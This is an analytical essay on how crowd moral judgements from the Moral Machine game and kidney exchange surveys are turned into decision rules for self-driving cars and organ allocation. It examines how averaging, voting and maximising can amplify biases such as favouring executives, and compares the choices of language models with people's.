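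Part of Furey and Hill's criticism is unfair. The game does cover recklessness, because it compares legal crossers with jaywalkers. They also say that it fails to control for the order of the dilemmas, but players' preferences were in the same direction early and late in a session. Their complaint about ambiguous pictures is stronger. When one of them asked relatives to play, the relatives disagreed over whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient, which casts some doubt on the high ranking of doctors. Furey and Hill also argue that the project has put people off self-driving cars and will lead to deaths by delaying them, but they offer little evidence for this beyond the project's prominence in Google searches.

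The philosopher John Harris went further in a 2020 critique that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair quote and answer. He compared the project to "deciding whether the world is flat by finding out what people would prefer". He argued that public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience, and that the game collects only thoughtless reactions. He also cited an English murder case against shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy, to show that the law does not let people kill the innocent out of necessity.

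Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that those sailors acted in an emergency, while regulators of self-driving cars are setting general rules in advance and can change the law. They say that philosophers can be wrong as well as majorities, and research has not shown that expertise protects moral judgements from the effects of wording and order. The kidney studies also give some reason to doubt that people would answer more consistently if they took longer. But Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair concede that there must be some way to disregard a majority that wants to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons. This concession supports much of Harris's argument about discrimination, because homeless people are a minority and the preference for executives is widespread.

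Trolley-style dilemmas are also remote from ordinary driving. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions*, the researcher Veljko Dubljević notes that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions, such as whether to drive slightly too fast. Data on such decisions might be better for training driverless cars.

Data on real collisions would be much worse than artificial dilemmas for measuring prejudice. Executives and homeless people differ in where and when they walk, so a researcher who found that cars hit one group more often would struggle to say why. In an artificial dilemma, the researcher can change only the victim's status and see whether the answer changes. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair add that the unrealistic setting arguably matters less when the finding is a contrast between two similar cases, although philosophers still dispute this defence. *How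 does the method change what we measure?*, which compares dilemmas in virtual reality with dilemmas in text, says that such studies can show where people's intuitions conflict with regulations, though they are not a blueprint for cars. The Moral Machine showed such a conflict over social status. Its estimate of how much status sways people is as useful to developers who want to remove that influence as to those who want to copy it.

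## How fitting and averaging turn a leaning into a rule

Noothigattu and colleagues turned the Moral Machine answers into a working decision rule. They describe their system as a proof of concept, but its formulas are simple enough to trace a leaning from players' clicks to a machine's decision. Researchers still use models of this kind. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), for example, fits a set of weights to each country's Moral Machine answers and treats the countries as voters.

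### From answers to weights

The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty count the characters of each type, such as boys, female doctors or homeless people. The other three record whether the group is in the car or on the road, whether it is crossing legally, and how many characters it has in total.

Each respondent gets a personal list of 23 weights, written β. To score an outcome x, the program multiplies each of its numbers by the matching weight and adds up the results, which gives β·x. People don't always choose the outcome that their own weights favour, so the model adds some random variation to each score. The probability that a respondent picks outcome x over outcome z is then

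P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 69% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

The program finds the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the β that makes the respondent's actual answers most probable. If x is the chosen outcome and z the rejected one in each pair, it maximises the sum of log Φ(β·(x − z)) over all the pairs. This sum has no local maximum lower than its highest one, so a computer can fit separate weights for each of more than a million people.

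Each person's fitted weights are rough, because about 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights precisely. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted weights led to the same group decision as the true ones 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out when they combine the voters' weights.

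### How well the weights predict people

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested similar scoring formulas on about 12.5 million real Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted each model to 80% of the decisions and used it to predict the rest. Unlike Noothigattu and colleagues, they fitted one set of weights to all the players together.

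A model that gave all people one weight and all pets another predicted 63.0% of the choices. Giving each of the 20 characters its own weight raised accuracy to 73.2%. Adding the traffic signal and whether the car had to swerve raised it to 76.3%, and a neural network, which can learn much more complicated patterns, reached 77.4%. A developer who weighted all people equally would therefore lose about ten percentage points of accuracy compared with one who weighted each character separately.

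Adding up weights doesn't always reproduce a leaning accurately. In one dilemma, an elderly woman was crossing legally and a girl illegally. Players saved the woman 34% of the time, but the model with 76.3% accuracy predicted 64%, because it gave too much weight to the traffic signal in a choice between old and young. A machine using that model would have saved the woman, against the preference of two-thirds of the players. So fitting can weaken a bias, or reverse it in particular cases. But modellers see this as a defect, and Agrawal and colleagues corrected it by adding inputs that showed when a dilemma was about age, status or one of four other contrasts. Accuracy rose to 77.1%, and the leaning towards the young became stronger where it had been too weak.

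### One set of weights for everybody

A car about to crash doesn't have time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights in advance, adding up everyone's β and dividing by the number of respondents. They prove that no other model of this type produces scores closer to the mean of the individual scores. In a dilemma, the system calculates one score for each option and picks the option with the highest score.

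When preferences are averaged, people who want equal treatment can dilute a preference for executives but cannot cancel it. Suppose 30% of respondents put a weight of +1.0 on being an executive and the other 70% put no weight on status. The average weight is +0.3, so the rule will favour an executive whenever the two groups at risk are otherwise equal. The 70% each contribute a zero, whether they have no opinion about status or firmly believe that cars should ignore it. Only respondents who would rather save the homeless person contribute the negative weights needed to cancel the preference.

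Noothigattu and colleagues report that their averaged model is 98.2% accurate with two options and 95.1% accurate with ten. Accuracy here is the share of 3,000 test dilemmas in which the model picked the winner of a simulated election, which is a different measure from the one behind the 73 to 77% in the other study. To simulate each election, the researchers repeatedly drew a respondent at random, used that person's fitted weights to rank the options, and combined the rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

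The 98.2% therefore shows that averaging is a good shortcut for a vote among the modelled respondents. It doesn't show that the models match the real people, because the averaged model and the election use the same fitted weights, so a mistake in those weights would affect both. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the 1.3 million people would have decided together. The figure also doesn't measure fairness. If most of the modelled respondents favour executives, the averaged model must favour them too to score well.

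### Why another voting rule would not help

Under this model, a developer who disliked the results generally could not change them by replacing the Borda count with another voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest average score wins, or at least ties for first place, under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because it moved up in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, including plurality, in which the option with the most first-place votes wins.

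If option a has a higher score than option b, the model is at least as likely to generate any given ranking with a above b as the same ranking with the two swapped. Every bloc of votes for b over a is therefore matched by an equal or larger bloc with the opposite preference, so a rule that meets the three conditions cannot elect b without also electing a.

Noothigattu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because nobody has to argue about which voting rule is best. But it also means that if the average weights favour executives, no ordinary voting rule will remove that preference. The condition about treating options alike does not prevent this. It only stops a rule from favouring an option because of its name, so a rule can meet the condition and still choose an option because there is an executive in it.

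The theorem applies only after everyone's preferences have been combined into one set of weights. It does not cover an election among separate models, a lottery, or a rule that takes earlier decisions into account. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the population with a few models rather than one, but concede that their theorem would not apply to that approach.

### From 69% to every time

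A decision rule that always picks the highest-scoring option can make a bias stronger than it was in the people whose choices it learned from. In an invented example, a model adds 1.0 for each person saved, adds another 0.2 if the person is an executive, and subtracts 0.3 if the person is homeless. Saving one executive then scores 1.2 and saving one homeless person scores 0.7. From this gap of 0.5, the model predicts that people will favour the executive in about 69% of choices, but the decision rule saves the executive every time. On the AMCE scale, the status effect is 0.38 in the people's choices and 1.00 in the rule's. The 0.38 in this example is close to the Moral Machine's measured effect of 0.35.

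Even if the scores differed by only 0.01, and the model predicted that 50.4% of choices favour the executive, the rule would still save the executive every time. Random errors in people's answers weaken the measured preference, but they don't change the rule's choice as long as the average still favours executives.

Real dilemmas rarely differ in status alone, and this limits the amplification. Suppose that the other differences between the two groups shift the gap up or down by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. Then the shares of cases that go to the executive's side are

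people: Φ(0.5 / √(1 + s²))

rule: Φ(0.5 / s)

If the groups are nearly identical apart from status (s = 0.2), people favour the executive's side 69% of the time and the rule does so 99% of the time. If the other differences matter a lot (s = 1), the shares are 64% for people and 69% for the rule. The rule is always more biased than the people, and the gap is much wider in close cases, where status decides the outcome.

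The additive formula can also extend a bias to choices that people who share the bias might reject. With the same invented weights, saving two executives scores 2.4 and saving three homeless people scores 2.1, so the car would let the three homeless people die to save the two executives. Someone who favours an executive over a homeless person when only one can be saved has not agreed to that.

Whether this counts as amplification depends partly on why the other 31% of choices favoured the homeless person. If everyone prefers the executive but sometimes chooses the homeless person by mistake, a rule that always saves the executive matches what people wanted. If 69% of people prefer the executive and 31% prefer the homeless person, the rule follows the majority, as any majority vote would. Voters might accept either defence, but in both cases a homeless pedestrian's chance of being saved in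 such a dilemma falls from 31% to zero when the rule replaces a randomly chosen human decision.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, object to this kind of certainty in general. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that fairness requires equal chances for people with equal claims to something. Broome thought it would be odd for someone with a slightly weaker claim to have no chance at all, so he proposed a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds. Jain and colleagues add that a program's estimate of someone's claim is uncertain, so always choosing the highest score means making the same mistakes about the same people. They give the example of hiring, where over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's tools and a low score from one system can lead many employers to reject a candidate.

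A car that drew lots using the model's own probabilities would save the executive 69% of the time. It would copy the bias without amplifying it, but it would still discriminate. Broome's lottery is fair only if the odds reflect real claims, and being an executive gives nobody a stronger claim to be saved. The argument for randomising is strongest where the scores are a poor measure of something that matters.

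### What averaging does to minorities

So far the voters have mostly leaned the same way. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, by Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton, examines what happens when they split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group having the same weights. Only the direction of a set of weights affects which option wins, so the researchers treat each group's preferences as an arrow of length one and measure disagreement by the angle between the arrows. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the share on which the two groups disagree equals the angle divided by 180°. Groups at 90° disagree on half of all dilemmas, and groups at 150° disagree on about 83%.

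The pooled rule is the average of the arrows, weighted by the size of the groups. The minority's share of the disputed cases is

minority's share = angle between the pooled rule and the majority ÷ angle between the two groups

If the weights of a 30% minority point 90° away from the majority's, the average points 23.2° away from the majority's direction, so the minority wins about 26% of the disputed cases (23.2 ÷ 90). At 150°, the average points 18.8° away, and the minority wins about 12.5%. At 180°, where the groups disagree about everything, it wins none. The more a minority disagrees, the smaller the share of disputes it wins, because opposite weights cancel out and leave the majority's direction in place.

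These figures assume honest answers, but people who know how the averaging works can exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that pull the average back to exactly what the majority wants. With a 30% minority, this leads to a stable outcome whenever the groups are less than about 155° apart, and the majority then wins every dispute. Beyond that angle no stable outcome exists, because whatever the two sides report, at least one could do better by changing its report. Exaggerating serves each member of a group individually, so they don't have to conspire.

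Strategic voting probably did little to distort the Moral Machine data. Players clicked on pictures instead of reporting weights, and the site was built to study people's judgements, so they had little reason to think they were programming a car. Strategic voting would be a greater risk if a government announced a binding online vote on crash rules. The even spread of dilemmas and the uniform groups are also simplifications. Feffer and colleagues maintain that the problem persists when opinions within a group vary, although the exact percentages would change.

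### Other ways to pool preferences

The median is often used to reduce the influence of exaggerated answers. One version takes the middle value of each weight separately. In the two-group case, this gives nobody a reason to lie, but it always chooses the majority's value where the groups disagree, even when everyone is honest. Another version, the geometric median, is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights. It is harder for one person to manipulate than the average, but it does not rule out strategic answers.

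Feffer and colleagues also consider a random dictator, a method that picks one person by lot and uses that person's preferences as the rule. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of getting its way. If 69% of people always favour executives and the rest never do, a fresh draw for each decision would favour executives about 69% of the time instead of every time. But the method ignores everyone except the person drawn, and Feffer and colleagues cite critics who say it leaves too much to chance, particularly for momentous social decisions. If a single draw set the rule for an entire fleet, a bigot's preferences could decide every crash.

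*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs no lottery, the angular mean. This is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to all the voters' directions. When there are two groups, its angle from each group is proportional to the other group's size. If a 30% minority is 150° from the majority, the angular mean lies 45° from the majority, and the minority wins 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, of the disputes.

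| Pooling method | Disputes won by a 30% minority at 90° | Disputes won at 150° |
|---|---|---|
| Average, honest answers | 26% | 12.5% |
| Average, strategic answers | 0% | 0% |
| Median of each weight | 0% | 0% |
| Random dictator | 30% | 30% |
| Angular mean, honest answers | 30% | 30% |

Baharav and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for any number of groups. In the long run, a group that makes up a given share of the voters agrees with the rule on at least that share of comparisons, provided the options are spread evenly in all directions. The guarantee includes comparisons on which everybody agrees, so it is weaker than a guarantee of a fair share of the disputes. It also holds only on average, and no fixed set of weights can ensure a fair share within every batch of decisions. The angular mean has no simple formula, so a computer has to approximate it. Voters can also manipulate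 it. If the groups are 90° apart and the minority is honest, a 70% majority that exaggerates its position by about 39° gets exactly the rule it wants.

Another approach keeps the voters' models separate and shares out decisions over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* notes that a bloc of 51% of voters can win every decision in a series of majority votes. The paper compares several proportional voting rules with a single model trained on equal numbers of Moral Machine answers from 197 countries. Even with equal samples, the single model made the same decision as a vote for the most popular option in 84% of rounds, and the proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly across countries.

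Proportional voting makes sense for a department that hires someone every year, because a group that loses this year can win next year. It is harder to justify for car crashes, because whether a pedestrian survives could depend on which voters had lost the previous few decisions. The minority would get a fairer share of the decisions, but later decisions can't compensate a pedestrian who is killed. Proportional rules are also open to strategic voting, and their results can depend on the order of the decisions.

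In practice, the choice of method may hardly matter for the Moral Machine. Baharav and colleagues fitted weights for 137 countries and found that the angle between two countries' weights was only 21° on average and 54° at most. The ordinary average and the angular mean were 0.03° apart. The proportional-voting experiment needed dilemmas generated to produce unusually high disagreement, because countries mostly agreed about random ones.

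To see what would happen with more disagreement, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that divided the countries most, the presence of a large woman and of a male executive. On those features, averaging gave the worst-served country 0.4 times its fair share of agreement, and the angular mean gave it 1.9 times. So the pooling method can matter for body size and status, which are among the features most relevant to discrimination. But all of these comparisons count each country as one voter, so they don't show how the methods treat people who disagree with most of their compatriots.

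### People outvoted and people harmed

All of these methods protect people whose opinions lose. Discrimination harms the people the rule does not save, who may be a different group. A voter who wants cars to stay on course can lose every dispute without being more likely to be hit. Children would be a small part of any electorate, yet respondents strongly favour them.

A proportional method would probably do little for homeless people. They were almost certainly a tiny fraction of the volunteers who played the Moral Machine. Suppose they made up 1% of the voters and all wanted cars to ignore status. A proportional method would give them about 1% of the disputed decisions. To the extent that voters agree in favouring executives, there are no disputed decisions to divide. Even a much more representative group of voters would probably still have favoured executives, since low earners did too.

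Choosing voters who have a stake in the decision can help. Some members of Noothigattu's team worked on a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen people, including donors, volunteers, employees and representatives of the organisations that receive the food. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. The recipients had representatives among the voters, unlike the pedestrians in the Moral Machine. Feffer and colleagues also argue that voting is not enough when values conflict, and that disadvantaged communities need a chance to discuss and contest a rule.

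Noothigattu and colleagues question their own list of features, asking whether a system should "really take into account things like gender and profession" when it decides who lives and who dies. They also point out that the list omits the probability and severity of harm, which a real car would have to consider. They propose adding ethical or legal principles over time, which would make decisions depend less on the learned preferences.

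That would not be enough to stop discrimination. A law requiring a car to ignore social status, unlike one requiring it to stay in its lane, does not determine what the car must do. If the car then falls back on the averaged weights, those weights still include the preference for executives.

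## How public judgments were turned into kidney priorities

Kidney exchanges use a written rule, so learned preferences have much less influence on the outcome. Many patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. An exchange swaps donors among these pairs, so that each patient gets a kidney from another pair's donor. All the operations in a swap have to happen at once, because a donor could otherwise back out after their own patient had received a kidney. This usually limits a swap to two, three or four pairs. Finding the best set of swaps for a whole pool is too complex for people, so countries including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms.

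An algorithm that maximizes the number of transplants will often find more than one way to reach that maximum. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with only one of the others, so one type B patient will miss out. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried using public judgments to choose between such patients. They write that in most working exchanges a committee sets the priorities in an ad hoc and often opaque way. Their system was a proof of concept, based on surveys from 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

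### Choosing which features may count

The researchers first asked 100 people to name four patient features that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped features that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
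| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, such as cancer prognosis | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future health and quality of life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

A category needed more supporters than opponents to remain under consideration, and race did not meet this requirement. All eight categories in the table did, and the researchers kept the top three because support dropped sharply after the third.

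Freedman and colleagues point out that people often show racial and gender biases they reject. Asking people for their principles first, which the Moral Machine did not do, can keep those biases out of the data, although the researchers concede that subtler ones may remain.

Screening is a much weaker safeguard against biases that people approve of. Only ten participants objected to using age, and the majority overruled them. The researchers had given age as an example of a feature a policy might use, which they admit probably raised the count in its favor. They chose it because it had often come up in informal trials and already played some part in US policy. Age would probably have passed anyway. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Almost all of them named age, unprompted,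 among the first relevant features, and almost all volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not matter. These findings do not settle whether a preference for younger patients is unjust.

The screening left out two features related to social status, contribution to society and criminal record, only because few people thought of them. Each had more supporters than opponents. Freedman and colleagues suggest that 30 of the 100 people surveyed might have approved of using criminal records if asked directly. A survey that listed the features and asked for a yes or no on each could have produced a criterion close to the preference for executives.

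The researchers also had to turn broad categories into specific facts about patients, using alcohol consumption for health behaviour and skin cancer in remission for general health. A participant who was thinking of diet when they said health behaviour should matter had not agreed that drinkers should wait longer.

### From comparisons to scores

A new group of 289 people then chose between hypothetical patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. These traits combine into eight profiles, and every participant judged all 28 possible pairs.

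| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rare drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, frequent drinker, healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70, rare drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, frequent drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rare drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, frequent drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, frequent drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

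These percentages also show how much each feature mattered. The four younger profiles won an average of 19.4 comparisons per participant. Six of those wins were against other younger profiles. The remaining 13.4 came from the 16 comparisons between a younger and an older patient, so participants chose the younger patient 84% of the time. By the same arithmetic, they chose the rare drinker over the frequent drinker 78% of the time and the patient without cancer 66% of the time.

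The scores in the last column come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile i a positive score p and assumes that

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A program finds the scores that best fit all 8,092 answers. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest to 1. They illustrate the method with three patients, a, b and c. If 63 of 100 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c, the fitted scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59, which don't match exactly because two ratios have to fit three results.

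The scores reflect how reliably people choose one patient over another, not the value of each patient. The top profile's score is almost ten times that of the young, healthy, frequent drinker because the model predicts that people will choose the first patient, who drinks rarely, about 91% of the time. They might do so for a very slight reason. If everyone thought the rare drinker had a marginally better claim, everyone would choose that patient, and the ratio would be enormous.

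Freedman and colleagues use the scores only to break ties, because they never asked participants about groups of different sizes. Their algorithm's first run ignores the profiles and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. The second run finds the highest total score among the solutions with at least Q transplants. An algorithm that only maximized the total score would save one patient with the top profile (1.0) over nine young, healthy, frequent drinkers (0.93 in total). Finding Q first prevents this kind of result, which the additive car formula allowed when it let two executives outweigh three homeless people.

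The size of the scores can still affect which tied solution is chosen. Saving one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile scores 1.003, while saving two young patients who rarely drink and have cancer scores 0.472. With evenly spaced weights that keep the same ranking (1, 0.999, 0.998, down to 0.993), the second solution would score slightly higher. But when the researchers simulated an exchange with those weights, almost the same patients received kidneys, so the ranking of the profiles mattered far more than the exact scores.

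### Who gained and who lost

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times for each algorithm. Pairs entered and left the pool every day, and half of the planned matches fell through, as many do in practice. The original algorithm matched about 62% of patients, whatever their profile. The adapted one matched about the same share overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Compared with the original, it matched patients with the three highest-ranked profiles more often and those with the three lowest-ranked profiles less often.

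In the survey, people had chosen the top profile about 15 times as often as the bottom one. The written part of the rule greatly weakened this preference, because most of a patient's chances depended on medical compatibility and the total number of transplants. When tied options differ by only one patient, however, the algorithm amplifies the preference, as the car rule did. It would always choose a young, healthy, frequent drinker over an old, healthy, rare drinker, although the predicted preference for the younger patient is 60%.

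Nearly all of the effect fell on patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Patients with type O can take kidneys only from type O donors, and donors with type AB can give only to type AB patients, so a pair with either is hard to place. Other pairs were matched at similarly high rates under both algorithms. The new priorities greatly reduced an old, frequent drinker's chances in a hard-to-match pair but had little effect in an easily matched one. Survey participants had not been told about blood types, yet their preferences did the most harm to people whose chances were already poor.

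Freedman and colleagues do not say whether this is a reason for or against such priorities, but they say that a real exchange should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other stakeholders. The United States has since done something similar for kidneys from deceased donors. In a 2022 exercise by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2022), 431 participants from the transplant community weighed patient attributes against each other. According to OPTN (2025), committees used the community's feedback to set initial weights and then had the resulting policies modelled. The committees could revise these weights.

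### Using more than one set of priorities

A single set of scores hides the fact that some participants preferred patients whom the majority ranked lower. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same survey to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary from person to person. Whenever a pair enters the simulated exchange, the new algorithm draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. It still maximises the number of transplants first.

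Freedman judged the algorithms by where each recipient stood in the drawn ranking, from 1 (most preferred) to 8. The median over 50 runs was 3.24 for the new algorithm, 3.66 for the fixed scores and 4.06 for an algorithm that ignored profiles. Part of the new algorithm's advantage is built in, because it is designed to satisfy the same drawn preferences that the measure uses. The measure also penalises equal treatment. The only algorithm that ignored age and drinking came last because it did not discriminate as survey participants did.

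Under the fixed scores, patients with the top profile almost always received a kidney. Under the new algorithm, the gaps between profiles were smaller, though it still favoured the profiles that most people favoured. Drawing from the full range of opinion weakened the bias without reducing the number of transplants, since all three algorithms matched about 62% of patients.

### The reasons behind the choices

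All these methods learn only which patient people chose, not why. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some participants thought that drinking mattered because a heavy drinker might not look after the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for damaging their health. The first reason no longer applies to someone who has been treated for alcoholism, but the second might. A weight on past drinking doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and a developer who sees only the choices cannot tell which one produced it.

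Half of the participants used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Two would have given patients lower priority for age only if they were much older than the others. A model with a single weight for age would extend that penalty to every year of difference, so a patient of 50 could lose a close case to one of 45. Some participants cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and some counted dependents only if they were young. The sample is far too small to show how common each rule is, but it shows that a fitted weight can discriminate in cases where the person whose judgments it was fitted to would not have.

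Four of the 20 participants changed their minds while explaining their reasoning. Some worried about their own biases, such as favouring parents because they were parents themselves, and hoped that an AI would be more objective. But a system trained on their choices would learn the biases they wanted it to correct. Seventeen participants wanted any use of AI to be cautious, with substantial human oversight.

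People may also prefer not to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 15 kidney choices to two groups, one of which could also flip a coin. That group flipped the coin in 275 of 930 choices, or about 30%. The other group had to pick a patient, and 83% of its choices went to the more popular one. If the groups were otherwise alike, people in the second group who would have flipped a coin if allowed must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time. Forced choices in the car surveys hid a similar reluctance about gender.

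### Language models choosing between patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave nine language models choices from several of these human studies. They presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose differently.

When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Their choices were less predictable when patients differed in their number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer. The eight profiles from the Freedman survey showed more fully how the models weighed one feature against another. The table applies the survey's arithmetic to the published results for people and four of the models.

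| Respondent | Chose the younger patient | Chose the rare drinker | Chose the patient without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 76% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 96% | 60% |

On every feature, all four models favoured the same kinds of patients as people did, but each had at least one preference that was stronger than people's. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the young more strongly than people did and gave drinking about the same weight. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave less weight to age than people did and more to drinking. These priorities were not very stable. When the researchers removed the memory of earlier questions, age became GPT-4o's top priority.

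The models diverged further from people's judgments on cases that people disagree about, which the researchers took from Boerstler and colleagues. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work after the transplant. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed objected to considering working hours, saying that they were medically irrelevant or that using them unfairly tied a kidney to productivity. A model that counts working hours could disadvantage patients who are too ill or disabled to work, which the public did not ask for.

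The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across 14 choices, 17.3% of human answers differed from the most common human answer. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times, and only 0.2 to 6.2% of its answers differed from its own most common one. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing a single model with many people because a hospital or company would probably put all its cases to one model. That seems right for measuring amplification, because a patient whom a sizeable minority of people would have chosen might have almost no chance with the model.

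Most models almost never chose a coin flip when offered one. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the others, but still much less often than people did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" rarely led the models to choose it more often. In the Penn State news article *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may flip coins because "they don't want to accept agency". The article's headline claim that chatbots do not make the same moral choices as humans is too sweeping, because the models matched the majority in clear-cut cases.

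Showing a model 20 of a person's past decisions did not reliably help it predict that person's next ones. Further training worked better. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on later decisions by the same people. Accuracy rose from between 54 and 58% to between 69 and 77%, which was at best about as good as a simple decision tree. The models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

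Before training, the models chose the lighter drinker much less often than people did. Afterwards, they did so about as often as people, so part of their improved alignment with people's choices came from learning to penalise drinking.

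## What language models choose in the same dilemmas

Researchers have to infer from a language model's answers how much weight it gives to a person being an executive, because they can't look this up in the model itself. The Moral Machine suits this purpose because a program can generate thousands of new dilemmas, and millions of people have already answered similar questions.

### Turning the game into text

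Kazuhiro Takemoto published a procedure for this in 2024. A program generates dilemmas by varying the game's nine features and describes both outcomes in words. The model has to pick one, and the program excludes replies without a clear choice. Takemoto calculates the model's nine AMCEs from the remaining replies and compares them with the players' nine.

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto gave each model 10,000 dilemmas, or 5,000 if it wrote out its reasoning before answering, which takes longer. A single distance then sums up how far the model is from the players:

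D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's AMCE for a feature and h is the players'.

Takemoto tested 75 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. The models had from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models made choices closer to the players'. The distance was roughly proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so it was about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large. This relationship accounts for half of the variation between models. The simplest version of the fitted equation gives a distance of about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 0.7 for one with 1,000 billion.

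Reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones. Takemoto estimates that it shortens the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion. Release date made no detectable difference after accounting for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is a short period for detecting a trend.

The distance combines nine features, so a model could get closer to human preferences overall by learning to save more lives and to put people before pets, even if its treatment of homeless people stayed the same or moved further from human choices. A smaller distance therefore doesn't show that larger models have a more human preference for executives.

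A short distance between a model's choices and people's choices also doesn't show where the model's leaning came from. Takemoto argues that the models cannot simply have memorised the answers, because the nine features combine in too many ways for the exact dilemmas to have appeared in their training text. That is probably right about individual dilemmas, but the Moral Machine's findings have been widely reported, and a model could learn from those reports that most people save the young.

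### What the distance rewards

This score's penalty for impartiality is easy to calculate. Suppose several models match the players on eight features and differ only on status, where the players' AMCE is 0.35.

| Model's AMCE for status | Share of dilemmas in which it spares the executive's side | Distance from the players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 67.5% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.25 |
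| 1.00 | 100% | 0.65 |

The model that ignores status scores worse than the one that spares the executive's side in 80% of dilemmas. Any model with a status effect between 0 and 0.70 scores better than the model that ignores status, and an effect of 0.70 means sparing the executive's side in 85% of dilemmas.

For age, the score barely separates a model that ignores age from one that always saves the young. The players' AMCE is 0.49, so the first model, with an AMCE of 0, is 0.49 away from them, and the second, with the maximum AMCE of 1, is 0.51 away.

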